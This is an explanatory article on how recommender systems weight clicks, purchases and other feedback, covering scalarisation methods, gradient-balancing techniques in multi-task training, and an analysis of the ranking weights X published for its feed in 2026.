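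In a real shop the totals usually change more smoothly than in this example, because visitors differ. If visitors' break-even ratios range from 8 to 30, raising the weight ratio from 14 to 16 changes the recommendations only for visitors whose break-even ratio lies between 14 and 16. Wilm and colleagues plotted the trade-off between click loss and order loss at 26 settings of the order weight. They had added a term to the training loss because models that take the weights as an input can cover only a narrow part of the front.

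### Minimising the worst shortfall

Other kinds of scalarisation can select C directly. *Chebyshev scalarisation* (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point that combines the best available value on each channel, here 100 clicks and 6 purchases, which no single item achieves. It then multiplies each channel's shortfall from the ideal by a weight and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest.

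With a weight of 1 on clicks and r on purchases, the largest weighted shortfalls are

A: 4r

B: 60

C: the larger of 30 and 2.5r

C wins at every ratio r between 7.5 and 24. If the shop may mix items, the best mix makes the two weighted shortfalls equal by showing A a fraction 15/(15 + r) of the time and B the rest.

| Weight ratio | Weighted sum, one item | Chebyshev, one item | Chebyshev, share of A in the best mix |
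|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | A | 75% |
| 10 | A | C | 60% |
| 15 | A or B | C | 50% |
| 20 | B | C | 43% |
| 30 | B | B | 33% |

The last column changes gradually, so the shop can choose its mix by choosing r. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) favours the Chebyshev rule for this reason. The paper proves that the rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, random or not, and that different weights select different points along a straight edge where a weighted sum gives only ties.

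Because the rule depends only on the largest shortfall, it can miss an improvement on another channel. At a ratio of 15, an item with 65 clicks and 3.5 purchases ties with C, although C is plainly better. Roijers and colleagues describe a version that breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls.

A less obvious problem is that the ideal point depends on which items the shop stocks. Suppose the shop adds a gimmick that gets 140 clicks and no purchases. The ideal click rate rises from 100 to 140. At a ratio of 15, each item's largest weighted shortfall is then 60 for A, 100 for B, 70 for C and 90 for the gimmick, so the shop switches from C to A because of a product it doesn't show. With a weighted sum, adding an item never changes the order of the others. The shop can avoid the problem by fixing the ideal point in advance.

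The shop also has to decide whether to apply the rule to each showing or to a whole session, because Chebyshev scores, unlike weighted sums, can't be added up across showings. Roijers and colleagues give an example with an ideal point of (3, 3) and two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total reaches the ideal, but each step on its own falls 3 short on one objective. A rule for whole sessions may therefore recommend B to a visitor who has clicked a lot without buying, and A to a visitor with the opposite history.

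A compromise between the two rules is to raise each weighted shortfall to a power before adding them up. At a ratio of 15, the plain sums are 60 for A, 60 for B and 67.5 for C, so C ranks last. With squared shortfalls, the sums are 3,600, 3,600 and about 2,306, so C ranks first. Neussel and Stein cite a proof that a high enough power lets a weighted sum reach every Pareto-optimal option, provided the set of options is finite and the values to be minimised are positive.

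For neural policies, the guarantees are weaker. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Chebyshev weights to explore *Pareto-stationary* policies. No small adjustment to such a policy improves all objectives at once, though a large change might.

### Setting a floor

The shop could instead maximise purchases subject to a minimum number of clicks. With a floor of 70 clicks, A and C qualify, and the shop picks C because it has more purchases. The shop can select any Pareto-optimal item this way by setting the floor at that item's click rate. If the shop can mix items, a floor of 70 leads to half A and half B, with 4 purchases, and a floor of 55 leads to one quarter A and three quarters B, with 5. YouTube has built constraints into a ranking function aimed at long-term satisfaction.

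The usual way to solve such a problem turns the constraint back into a weight. Beutler and Ross, in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, did this for a process with a limit on average cost. In the shop, the new objective is

purchases + λ × (clicks − 70)

The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. It is the weight of a click when a purchase has weight 1, so the weight ratio is 1/λ. Here λ should be 1/15, because moving showings from B to A loses one purchase for every 15 clicks gained. The shop chooses only the floor, and the weight follows from the data. If B's purchase rate were 5 per thousand instead of 6, the ratio would move to 20 without anyone resetting it. If the floor were 30 clicks, showing only B would meet it and λ would be zero.

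With λ = 1/15, the objective equals 4 for A, for B and for every mix of them. This is the correct maximum number of purchases subject to the click floor, but because the policies tie, the objective can't determine which one to use. Always showing B scores the same as the half-and-half mix but falls 30 clicks short of the floor. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy earns the same on average against an opponent who plays at random, but most would lose to an opponent who adapted.

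Algorithms that learn the multiplier face the same problem. They raise λ after a batch of showings with too few clicks and lower it after a batch with more than enough. When λ is slightly above 1/15, the shop shows A, which gets more clicks than the floor requires, so the algorithm lowers λ. In the next batch the shop shows B, which gets too few, so the algorithm raises λ. Over time the shop averages 70 clicks and 4 purchases. If it stops updating and keeps the latest policy, it gets either 100 clicks or 40.

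Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that continually updating the multipliers meets the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best possible result, closer with smaller update steps. This holds even if no single policy along the way is close to optimal. They therefore train a policy that takes the current multipliers as an input, and keep adjusting the multipliers while the system is in use. Ding, Wei and colleagues warn in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that the oscillation can violate constraints, and develop methods whose final policy converges.

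None of these multiplier methods will find C, because they maximise a weighted sum at each step. A shop that can't mix items has to check which ones meet the floor and compare their purchases. That is easy with three items, but when choices affect later visits, even deciding whether any non-random policy satisfies the constraints can be computationally intractable.

A floor and a fixed weight also respond differently when click rates change. Suppose all click rates fall by a fifth, to 80 for A and 32 for B. To keep 70 clicks, the shop must show A 79% of the time, and purchases drop from 4 to 2.8. With a fixed weight ratio of 20, it would still show B. A fixed weight suits a shop that knows what a click is worth to it, for example because advertisers pay per click, while a floor suits one that has promised somebody a certain number of clicks.

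Many shops know neither figure. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. They suggest computing the available outcomes before asking anyone for a preference. The shop's managers would then choose between, say, 100 clicks with 2 purchases, 70 with 4, and 40 with 6.

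## When channels compete for a shared model

In the two-item shop, the weights on separate click and purchase losses didn't affect the predictions, because the model could learn all four probabilities exactly. Real recommenders can't do that, and their heads share most of the model. The lower layers turn the platform's data about the visitor and the item into a list of numbers, the *shared representation*, and each head computes its prediction from that list. If the list can't hold all the information the heads need, improving the click prediction may make the purchase prediction worse, and the training weights affect which prediction gets worse.

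### One number for three channels

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when this happens for a simple model. Their linear network computes q weighted sums of its inputs (q is the *hidden width*). Each of k heads predicts its own channel as a weighted sum of those q numbers, and the loss is squared error.

If q is at least k, the network can use a separate number for each channel. Every head then reaches the lowest loss a linear model can achieve, for any positive weights, and the Pareto front is a single point. The same holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. If q is smaller than k, the heads cannot all reach their lowest loss at once.

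Suppose a shop records clicks, purchases and reviews, and the best linear predictions for any two of these channels have a correlation of −0.2. If the hidden width is 1, the network computes a single number for each showing, and each head multiplies it by its own coefficient. We can measure how useful this number is for a channel by the share of variation in the channel's best prediction that it accounts for.

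A network specialised in two channels can reproduce 60% of the variation in each, but none in the third. A balanced network can reproduce 36% in all three. The balanced network is Pareto-optimal, but the three possible specialised networks average 40% on every channel. The balanced network therefore doesn't win under any weights, like item C in the previous section.

The gap comes from the signs of the coefficients. Two heads can share a number even if their channels move in opposite directions, because one coefficient can be positive and the other negative. If we plot the three channels' results on three axes, each combination of signs gives a curved surface of reachable results. Reversing all the signs gives the same surface, so k channels give 2^(k−1) surfaces, here four. The balanced network lies where three of them meet, at the bottom of a valley. Each surface slopes differently there,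 so for any weights, we can raise the weighted sum by moving along at least one of them.

For width 1, Hu and colleagues prove, under mild technical assumptions, that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal result only if one can flip the signs of some channels' best predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two channels, so a shop that records only clicks and purchases doesn't have the problem. With three channels, it is impossible if exactly one or all three correlations are negative. If the sign of each correlation were a coin flip, the condition would hold half the time with three channels and one time in 64 with five.

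Feedback isn't random. Likes and shares probably rise together, which helps at width 1. But when the width is one less than the number of channels, the condition applies to the inverse of the correlation matrix, and three channels with equal positive correlations do not meet it.

Hu and colleagues also trained width-1 networks to predict the torque in three robot arms. With 100,000 random weightings, the results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the Pareto front, where one or two predictions are good and the rest are poor. Two versions of multiple-gradient descent (described below) found balanced results in the middle. Choosing at random between two trained networks would also fill the valley, just as mixing items did, but the shop would have to store both networks, so the improvement would come from the extra capacity.

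The proofs cover only linear networks with widths of 1 and k − 1. Judged by width alone, industrial models have enough room for every head. He, Chen and colleagues report in *MultiBalance* (2024) that the shared representation in Meta's recommenders usually has about a thousand numbers, and the advertising model they tested had three heads. But the layers below have to produce those numbers for a huge variety of users and items, and they may lack the capacity or data to give every head what it needs, so whether channels compete in such a model has to be tested.

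### Many clicks, few purchases

Even a model with enough capacity may fail to learn a channel well if another dominates training. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A head's own parameters respond only to that head's loss, but the shared parameters respond to the weighted sum of all the gradients.

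Suppose the model has two shared parameters, and the gradient is (6, 2) for the click loss and (−1, 1) for the purchase loss. Lowering the second parameter reduces both losses, but lowering the first reduces the click loss and raises the purchase loss. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding gives −6 + 2 = −4. A negative result means that the gradients *conflict*, meaning that a small gradient descent step on one loss alone increases the other.

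With equal weights, the gradients add up to (5, 3). A step against this sum lowers the click loss at a rate of 36 per unit of step size and raises the purchase loss at a rate of 2. If the click weight is 1 and the purchase weight is r, the click loss falls at a rate of 40 − 4r and the purchase loss at a rate of 2r − 4. Both losses fall if r is between 2 and 10, so the conflict doesn't rule out progress on both channels. With equal weights, the purchase loss rises because the click gradient is about 4.5 times as long as the purchase gradient. *Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), a survey, also distinguishes between large gradients dominating the others and gradients pointing in opposing directions.

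Clicks tend to have larger gradients than purchases because they are more frequent. Suppose both heads have learned the average rates in the two-item shop, 7% for clicks and 0.4% for purchases. The model could now learn a feature that raises the log-odds of both responses by the same small amount. For a response with average rate p, the expected gradient towards learning this feature is proportional to p(1 − p), the factor that also skewed the AUC weights. The click gradient is therefore about 16 times as large as the purchase gradient, or about 180 times at Taobao's rates.

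A purchase weight of 16 would make the two expected gradients equal but wouldn't add information. In 16,000 showings, the shop gets about 1,120 clicks and 64 purchases. The weight multiplies the chance variation in those 64 purchases, so the purchase gradient becomes about four times as noisy as the click gradient. A large model may then fit the peculiarities of those 64 buyers.

In *SMES*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models of increasing size on one of Kuaishou's public datasets. As the models grew, predictions of viewing time kept improving, but predictions of likes and follows could get worse, which is a sign of overfitting on these rare responses.

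Purchase prediction also benefits from sharing a model with clicks, so giving it a separate model isn't an obvious solution. Tejera Vicente and colleagues describe a design in which the click and purchase predictors share only the table that turns identifiers, such as those of users and items, into numbers. The purchase predictor can then use what the table has learned from the much larger number of clicks.

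### Letting the training set the weights

Adaptive methods change the loss weights during training. Four common ones can treat the same two gradients differently.

*Uncertainty weighting* gives each loss L a trainable number s and minimises e^(−s)L + s. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification* (2026) interprets s as the task's estimated uncertainty, so more uncertain tasks get less weight. For a fixed L, the minimum is at e^(−s) = 1/L, which means a loss half as large gets twice the weight. With perfect predictions in the two-item shop, the average log loss is 0.247 for clicks and 0.026 for purchases, so purchases would get nearly ten times the weight of clicks.

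*GradNorm* adjusts the weights until the weighted gradients have similar lengths, with longer gradients for channels whose losses have fallen more slowly. If both channels learn at the same pace, the weight ratio in the example is 4.5.

*Multiple-gradient descent* aims to lower every loss at each step. It uses the nonnegative weights, summing to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Here the weights are 0.12 for clicks and 0.88 for purchases, which lower both losses at the same rate. Training stops when no small step can lower all the losses. Lin and colleagues point out that the method has no systematic way to incorporate a preferred trade-off. On their synthetic problem, ten runs all ended near the middle of the Pareto front.

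*Gradient projection*, also called PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The click gradient becomes (4, 4), the purchase gradient becomes (−0.4, 1.2), and their sum is (3.6, 5.2). Weighting the original click gradient by 1.1 and the original purchase gradient by 3 gives the same sum.

The table scales each method's step so that the click weight is 1.

| Method | Purchase weight | Fall in click loss | Fall in purchase loss |
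|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 36 | −2 |
| Gradient projection | 2.7 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| GradNorm, equal pace | 4.5 | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

All three adaptive methods in the table improve both losses. A fixed purchase weight of 5 would too, but the adaptive methods find a workable weight without a search and change it as the gradients change.

### Is a plain sum good enough?

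Kurin, De Palma and colleagues doubted that these methods were worth the trouble (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). They compared several, including multiple-gradient descent and gradient projection, with a plain sum of the losses. The tests covered overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of faces, street scenes, and sets of 10 and 50 robot-control tasks. All the methods used standard regularisation, meaning techniques that limit overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or stopping training early.

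No method consistently beat the plain sum, and most took longer. Gradient projection was about 35 times slower on the face data because it computed a separate gradient over all the shared parameters for each attribute. On the 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while gradient projection and multiple-gradient descent took more than a week.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies compared the methods with poorly regularised sums. Multiple-gradient descent, for example, can stop where two gradients point in opposite directions, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. This regularises the model in a similar way to stopping training early. They offer regularisation only as a partial explanation, and they don't rule out problems on which the plain sum does worse.

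Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, measured how closely each task's gradient aligned with the average gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Equal weights performed as well as the adaptive methods where alignment was about 0.7, as in a simple street-scene problem with two tasks. Equal weights did worse on a harder version with three tasks, where alignment was about 0.45, and on predicting 11 properties of molecules, where it was about 0.3.

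They then averaged the weights that an adaptive method had used and trained again with those averages held fixed. The table shows average performance relative to a separate model for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from an adaptive run | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (classify one, redraw one) | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, hard version | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
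| Molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The fixed weights recovered most or nearly all of the gain, so the benefit came mainly from having better weights rather than from changing them at every step. But fixed weights could be unstable, and another set of them for the molecules gave results ranging from about −50% to −95%. *AutoScale* (2025) also calls finding the weights a major open challenge, because the usual search requires many training runs.

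Hu and colleagues dispute the stronger conclusion that weighted sums are always sufficient. Their theorem shows that sometimes no choice of weights can produce certain balanced results. They say they are not trying to refute the experiments, and the two sets of findings are fairly consistent. Without extra regularisation, the plain sum in the face experiment quickly drove the training loss on each task towards its lowest possible value, which suggests that the model had enough capacity for all 40 tasks. Under the theory, any positive weights will work in that case. The experiments also compared overall performance, whereas the theorem concerns the full range of trade-offs. A platform that needs a particular balance in a small model has more reason to worry about the theorem than one that wants good average predictions from a large model.

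### Weighting in small and large models

If weights matter because model capacity is limited, their effect should shrink as models grow. Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025) carefully tested this in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, though with a different kind of weight. Matrix factorisation starts with a large table that has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the user has interacted with the item. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, then multiplies the lists together to approximate the table. The length of the lists, called the rank, limits how much detail the model can reproduce.

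Almost all the entries in the table are 0s, so practitioners usually give the 1s more weight. Ayoub and colleagues tried weights of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and larger weights if 20 did best on validation data. They used two film datasets and one song dataset, each with 10 million to 57 million interactions. They tested four versions of the model at ranks of 10, 100 and 1,000, and a fifth with no rank limit. They tuned the regularisation separately for each version and scored the rankings on three measures, using interactions held back from training.

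Weighting gave the better result in 34 of 36 comparisons at rank 10, 26 of 36 at rank 100, and about two thirds at rank 1,000. With no rank limit, it did better in only 3 of 9, and its best weight was just 2.

On the song data, a heavy weight made up for much of what a smaller model lacked, but a larger model did better without any weighting. The measure was nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of a list. Standard factorisation at rank 1,000 scored 0.231 without weighting and 0.322 with a weight of 21, while the model with no rank limit scored 0.344 without weighting. On one of the film datasets, however, a weighted model of rank 1,000 had the best score of all, 0.409 against 0.407, though the difference was no larger than the standard error.

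Regularisation also matters, because penalising large parameters pulls predictions towards zero and extra weight on the examples labelled one raises them again. Some of the benefit that practitioners attribute to weighting may therefore come from offsetting their own regularisation penalty. The study weighted recorded interactions against missing ones within a single channel, so it doesn't settle how to weight purchases against clicks. It does support the idea that a small model can't fit all the data well and that the weights influence which data it fits.

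### Tests on industrial recommenders

Channels can compete even in very large industrial recommenders. In Meta's advertising model, He and colleagues found that gradients for clicks were much larger than those for conversions after a click or after a view, and dominated training. Their method, MultiBalance, modifies multiple-gradient descent by smoothing the gradient sizes over time and using gradients for the shared representation instead of the billions of parameters beneath it. The weights settled at around 0.25 for clicks, 0.4 for conversions after a click and 0.35 for conversions after a view.

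The next table shows percentage improvements in normalised entropy over equal weights. Normalised entropy is a model's log loss divided by the log loss of always predicting the average rate. Meta considers a gain above 0.05% significant. Feeds A and B are two models for ranking posts, and the result for each is an average over its channels.

| Method | Feeds A | Feeds B | Ads: conversion after click | Ads: conversion after view | Ads: click |
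|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.291 | 0.488 | 0.111 | −0.154 | −0.200 |
| Gradient projection | 0.200 | 0.213 | −0.100 | −0.154 | −0.222 |
| MultiBalance | 0.476 | 0.738 | 0.091 | −0.014 | −0.032 |

In the feeds, all three methods improved the average. In advertising, uncertainty weighting improved conversion prediction for one channel but worsened it for the other two, and gradient projection worsened it for all three. He et al. suspect that the feed channels gain more from sharing because they have more in common. Some methods also slow training too much to be practical. Two that balanced gradients over parts of the shared parameters cut training speed by 68% to 83%, while MultiBalance cut it by 0.4%.

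MultiBalance doesn't report a comparison with tuned fixed weights. Since its weights settled at nearly constant values, training with 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35 from the start might have worked about as well, as fixed weights did in most of Gama and Grassi's tests.

*Not Only NTP* (2026), from the Chinese delivery and services company Meituan, found that a simple weighted sum was enough to train a model that predicts the next item a user will choose and has two auxiliary losses. The main results varied by less than 1% with auxiliary weights between 0.05 and 0.20. Accuracy fell above about 0.3, which fits the idea that the auxiliary gradients had begun to interfere. Adding gradient projection improved results only modestly further, since projection corrects conflicts in the gradients' directions but not differences in their size. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For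 Multi-task Learning* (2025) found a more direct trade-off on a Taobao dataset with about 1.7 billion examples. One setting of its projection method improved predictions of wish-list additions, while the opposite setting improved predictions of purchases and cart additions.

Some platforms change the model's structure so that less depends on the weights. Kuaishou's system still trains on a weighted sum of losses, but it divides part of the model into many small sections, called experts. For each showing, all channels use a few shared experts, and each also uses a few of its own. Zhang and colleagues report that this design raised viewing time by 0.31% in online tests.

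Girija, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Ranking Heads*, warn that giving more weight to a rare slice of the data can improve predictions for that slice but make overall results worse. Their alternative lets YouTube isolate a new channel completely by adding a small head for it. This head takes the shared representation as input but sends no gradient back into it, so it can't harm the existing heads, however large its loss weight is.

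The drawback is that the shared layers don't adapt to the new head. Girija and colleagues compared isolated heads with fully trained ones for the same responses. For clicks, the isolated head had an AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.781 for the fully trained one. For positive sentiment, a much rarer signal, the figures were 0.9553 and 0.9557. The isolated head did almost as well on the rare signal, probably because the shared layers had already learned most of the relevant patterns from more frequent feedback.

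## Why a weight is not a measure of importance

In the two-item shop, clicks have a weight of 1 and purchases a weight of 10. The shop still shows A, the item with more clicks and fewer purchases, so purchases influence the ranking less than clicks do. Even if both heads predict perfectly, the weights in the ranking formula don't measure how much each channel affects the order.

### Weight times spread

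A channel changes the ranking only through the differences it creates between candidates' scores. If every product had the same predicted purchase rate, the purchase term would add the same amount to every score, and even a weight of 1,000 would leave the order unchanged. The break-even ratio for A and B is 15 because their click rates are 15 times as far apart as their purchase rates, so purchases need 15 times the click weight to have equal influence on their order.

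In a large catalogue, the gap between a channel's predictions for two items varies from pair to pair. We can summarise these gaps by the channel's *spread*, the standard deviation of its predictions across the candidates. A channel's *effective influence* is the size of its weight multiplied by its spread.

Suppose the shop now has thousands of products, with a spread of 0.03 for clicks and 0.002 for purchases, the same as for A and B alone. Suppose also that the two predictions are unrelated and follow bell curves. Half of all pairs then conflict, meaning that one product has more predicted clicks and the other more predicted purchases. At a weight ratio of r, the share of conflicting pairs in which the product with more purchases ranks higher is

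(2/π) arctan(r/15)

| Weight ratio | Influence of clicks | Influence of purchases | Conflicting pairs ranked by purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 91% |

With two items, raising the ratio from 14 to 16 switched the recommendation. In the large catalogue, the same change reverses about 4% of the conflicting pairs, and the scores in those pairs were already nearly equal. Small adjustments matter most when the channels have similar influence. A 10% increase in the purchase weight reverses 3% of conflicting pairs if the ratio starts at 15, but less than 1% if it starts at 100.

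The spread of the predictions can also change while the weights stay the same. If an earlier selection stage keeps only products with high predicted clicks, the click predictions of the remaining candidates will be more alike. If their spread falls from 0.03 to 0.01, a purchase weight 5 times the click weight would be enough to give purchases equal influence. Similarly, a purchase head with little training data may predict close to 0.4% for every product. As it trains on more data and learns to distinguish between products, purchases gain influence.

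If the shop earns 5 cents from a click and a dollar from a purchase, it maximises its expected income by weighting purchases 20 times as heavily as clicks, whatever the spreads of the predictions. If the purchase predictions hardly differ, the shop has little to gain by sorting on them, and their small influence is correct. Dividing each prediction by its spread would make equal weights give equal influence, which isn't necessarily what the shop wants.

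Dividing by the spread also makes the order of two items depend on the other candidates. With only A and B, equal weights on the rescaled predictions give a tie. If the shop adds the gimmick with 140 clicks and no purchases, the spreads change to 0.041 for clicks and 0.0025 for purchases. Equal weights now have the same effect as weighting purchases 16.5 times as much as clicks on the original predictions, and B moves ahead of A.

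There can also be engineering reasons to avoid this. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the code of the social network X, the site stores scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them when a user refreshes the feed. Reusing scores is safer if a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts were in its batch.

### Overlapping channels

Suppose the shop starts recording whether visitors enlarge a product's photo. They do so 50 times per 1,000 showings of A and 20 times per 1,000 showings of B, exactly half as often as they click. For these two items, the new channel adds no information beyond clicks. But with a weight of 1, it adds 0.03 to A's lead and raises the break-even ratio from 15 to 22.5. A shop using a ratio of 20 would switch from B to A without changing its click or purchase weight.

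The formula has counted the same preference twice. More generally, if two terms have influences a and b and their predictions have correlation ρ, their combined influence is

√(a² + b² + 2ρab)

In the large catalogue, suppose the shop gives photo views enough weight to match the influence of clicks, which is 0.03. If clicks and photo views were uncorrelated, their combined influence would be 0.042. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.057, and purchases need a weight ratio of about 28 to match it. Negative correlation reduces the combined influence. In the two-item shop, clicks and purchases point in opposite directions, so at a weight ratio of 15 they cancel out and the items tie.

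On platforms that combine dozens of channels, splitting one kind of response into several can raise its total influence even if each new weight looks modest. One way to check a channel's influence is to remove it from the formula and count how many of the top items change. This test accounts for the spread of the channel's values, but it can understate the influence of overlapping channels. If the shop removes only clicks or only photo views, the top items change little because the other channel remains, so it has to remove both to see their combined influence.

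### What X's weights multiply

X published the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying a post's link 20. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post.

Many readers took these weights as points for actions users had already taken. Social Media Today, for example, described replies as "weighted at around 5 points per action". Others divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The next day, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will respond in each way, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. According to X, the probability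 of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all.

Suppose a viewer has a 3% chance of liking an average post and a 0.003% chance of reporting it. The like term adds 0.015 to the post's score and the report term subtracts 0.007, less than half as much. But the ranking depends on how scores differ between posts, not on these averages. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance of a report for a more provocative post, that post loses 0.234, about 16 times what a 3% chance of a like adds. The report term may therefore barely affect how most posts rank against each other, yet still push a few far down the feed.

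X's explanation is also a little odd if the weights are supposed to express value, because multiplying by the probability already accounts for rarity. If a report were only twice as bad as a like is good, a weight of −1 would be right, and reports should have almost no influence on most rankings. Raising the weight because reports are rare is a decision about how much influence they should have, which is different from estimating how much harm a report indicates. The published weight combines the two, and nobody outside X can separate them.

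The same problem affects comparisons over time. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, discussed the weights that Twitter (now X) released in 2023. Taken at face value, a like was worth half a retweet, and a reply was worth 27 likes. In August 2026, a like still had half the weight of a repost, but a reply had only five times the weight of a like. This doesn't show that X now cares less about replies, because the company had replaced the prediction model in the meantime. If the new reply predictions vary more from post to post, a lower weight could give them the same influence.

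Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X's Keith Coleman has said the company published the code so that outsiders could audit it. To audit the influence of each channel, they would also need predictions for real viewers and posts, and they would have to include the adjustments made after the sum. For instance, Antipov reports that X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted it. Before this adjustment, such a post needs a score a third higher to tie with a post from a followed account, whatever mix of likes and replies produced it.

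### Four months of changes

Platforms often adjust their weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that Twitter had updated its 2023 file once since releasing it. For the 2026 version, Mick's early December thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists the changes since August. Mick reads each release with the help of an AI model, so the thread's figures are less certain than the August ones.

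| Response | Weight in August | Relative to a like | Weight in early December | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Share by private message | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −62 | −31.2 | −44 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | −86 | −55.72 | −79 |
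| Mute the author | −58.8 | −118 | −58.8 | −83 |
| Report | −234 | −468 | −234 | −331 |

The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29%, but the weight of a like grew by 42%, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to 79. It became stronger relative to private shares, follows and copied links, whose weights stayed the same. Whether X has become stricter about unwanted posts therefore depends on which other actions those posts attract. A post that many viewers would like but some would dismiss now does slightly better than it would have under the August weights, while one that gets its score from copied links does worse.

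The ratio of the penalty to the weight on a like didn't fall steadily, either. It had dropped to 75 by early November, then rose again with the latest increase in the penalty. In Mick's figures, the penalty rose by exactly 10% twice, from 43.2 to 47.52 and then to 52.272, and then by 1.5% and 5%. Staff seem more likely to have been adjusting the penalty and watching the results than revising an estimate of how much an unwanted post harms a viewer. If "not interested" behaved like purchases in the large catalogue, a 10% increase would reverse at most 3% of the conflicting pairs.

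### Weights that favour what users value

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out which weights are best in a simple case. The system can show a user either of two items, and the user values one more, meaning they would prefer it on reflection. The system predicts the user's responses to both items and shows the one with the higher weighted score. The best weights are those most likely to give the more valued item the higher score.

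Two properties of each channel matter. *Value-faithfulness*, written F_k, is how much more likely a user is to respond to the item they value than to the other item in a pair. A like usually has higher value-faithfulness than a click, partly because of clickbait. The error variance, σ_k², measures how much the prediction would vary if the model were trained on different samples of data. It differs from the spread of predictions across candidates, which can be wide because the items really are different.

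The more valued item leads by M = w_1F_1 + ... + w_KF_K on average. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the variance of its lead is 2V, where V = w_1²σ_1² + ... + w_K²σ_K². The probability that it ranks first is then

Φ(M / √(2V))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Maximising this probability means maximising M/√V. At the maximum, a small change in any weight must change M and √V by the same proportion, so

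F_k / M = w_kσ_k² / V

M and V are the same for every channel. Each weight must therefore be proportional to F_k/σ_k², value-faithfulness divided by error variance.

For example, if two channels have value-faithfulness 2 and 1 and error variances 4 and 1 (in convenient units, not probabilities), the formula gives weights of 2/4 and 1/1. Scaled to sum to one, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

| Weights | Chance that the more valued item ranks first |
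|---|---|
| Only the more faithful channel | 76.0% |
| Only the less faithful channel | 76.0% |
| 2/3 and 1/3, in proportion to faithfulness | 80.4% |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 82.9% |
| 1/3 and 2/3, the best weights | 84.1% |

The best weights give the more faithful channel half the weight of the other. Yet the two channels have equal influence, because each contributes 2/3 to the average lead and adds an error with a standard deviation of 2/3. Anybody reading the formula would conclude that the less faithful channel matters twice as much.

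The result depends on the errors being independent. If the platform adds an exact copy of the second channel, errors included, and applies the formula to each channel separately, the copy gets the same weight as the original. The chance of getting the order right then falls from 84.1% to 82.9%. With ten identical versions it falls to 78%, barely better than using one channel alone. Replacing the separate variances with the full table of variances and covariances fixes this. The same derivation still works, but some weights may be negative.

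A rare response can deserve a larger weight than a common one because the shop can estimate its rate with a smaller absolute error. Suppose that, when the shop compares two products, the more valued one gets on average 10 more clicks and 2 more purchases per 1,000 showings, so purchases have a fifth of the value-faithfulness of clicks. If the shop estimates each rate p by counting responses in n showings, the error variance is p(1 − p)/n. At average rates of 7% for clicks and 0.4% for purchases, this variance is about 16 times larger for clicks. Purchase estimates have larger errors relative to the purchase rate, but the formula uses absolute errors. The best purchase weight is therefore about 3.3 times the click weight.

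In this calculation, a response's rarity alone has little effect on its weight. For a rare response, the error variance is close to p/n, so the weight is roughly proportional to F/p, the difference between the two items divided by the average rate. This relative difference is 14% for clicks and 50% for purchases. A response a hundred times rarer with the same relative difference would get almost the same weight.

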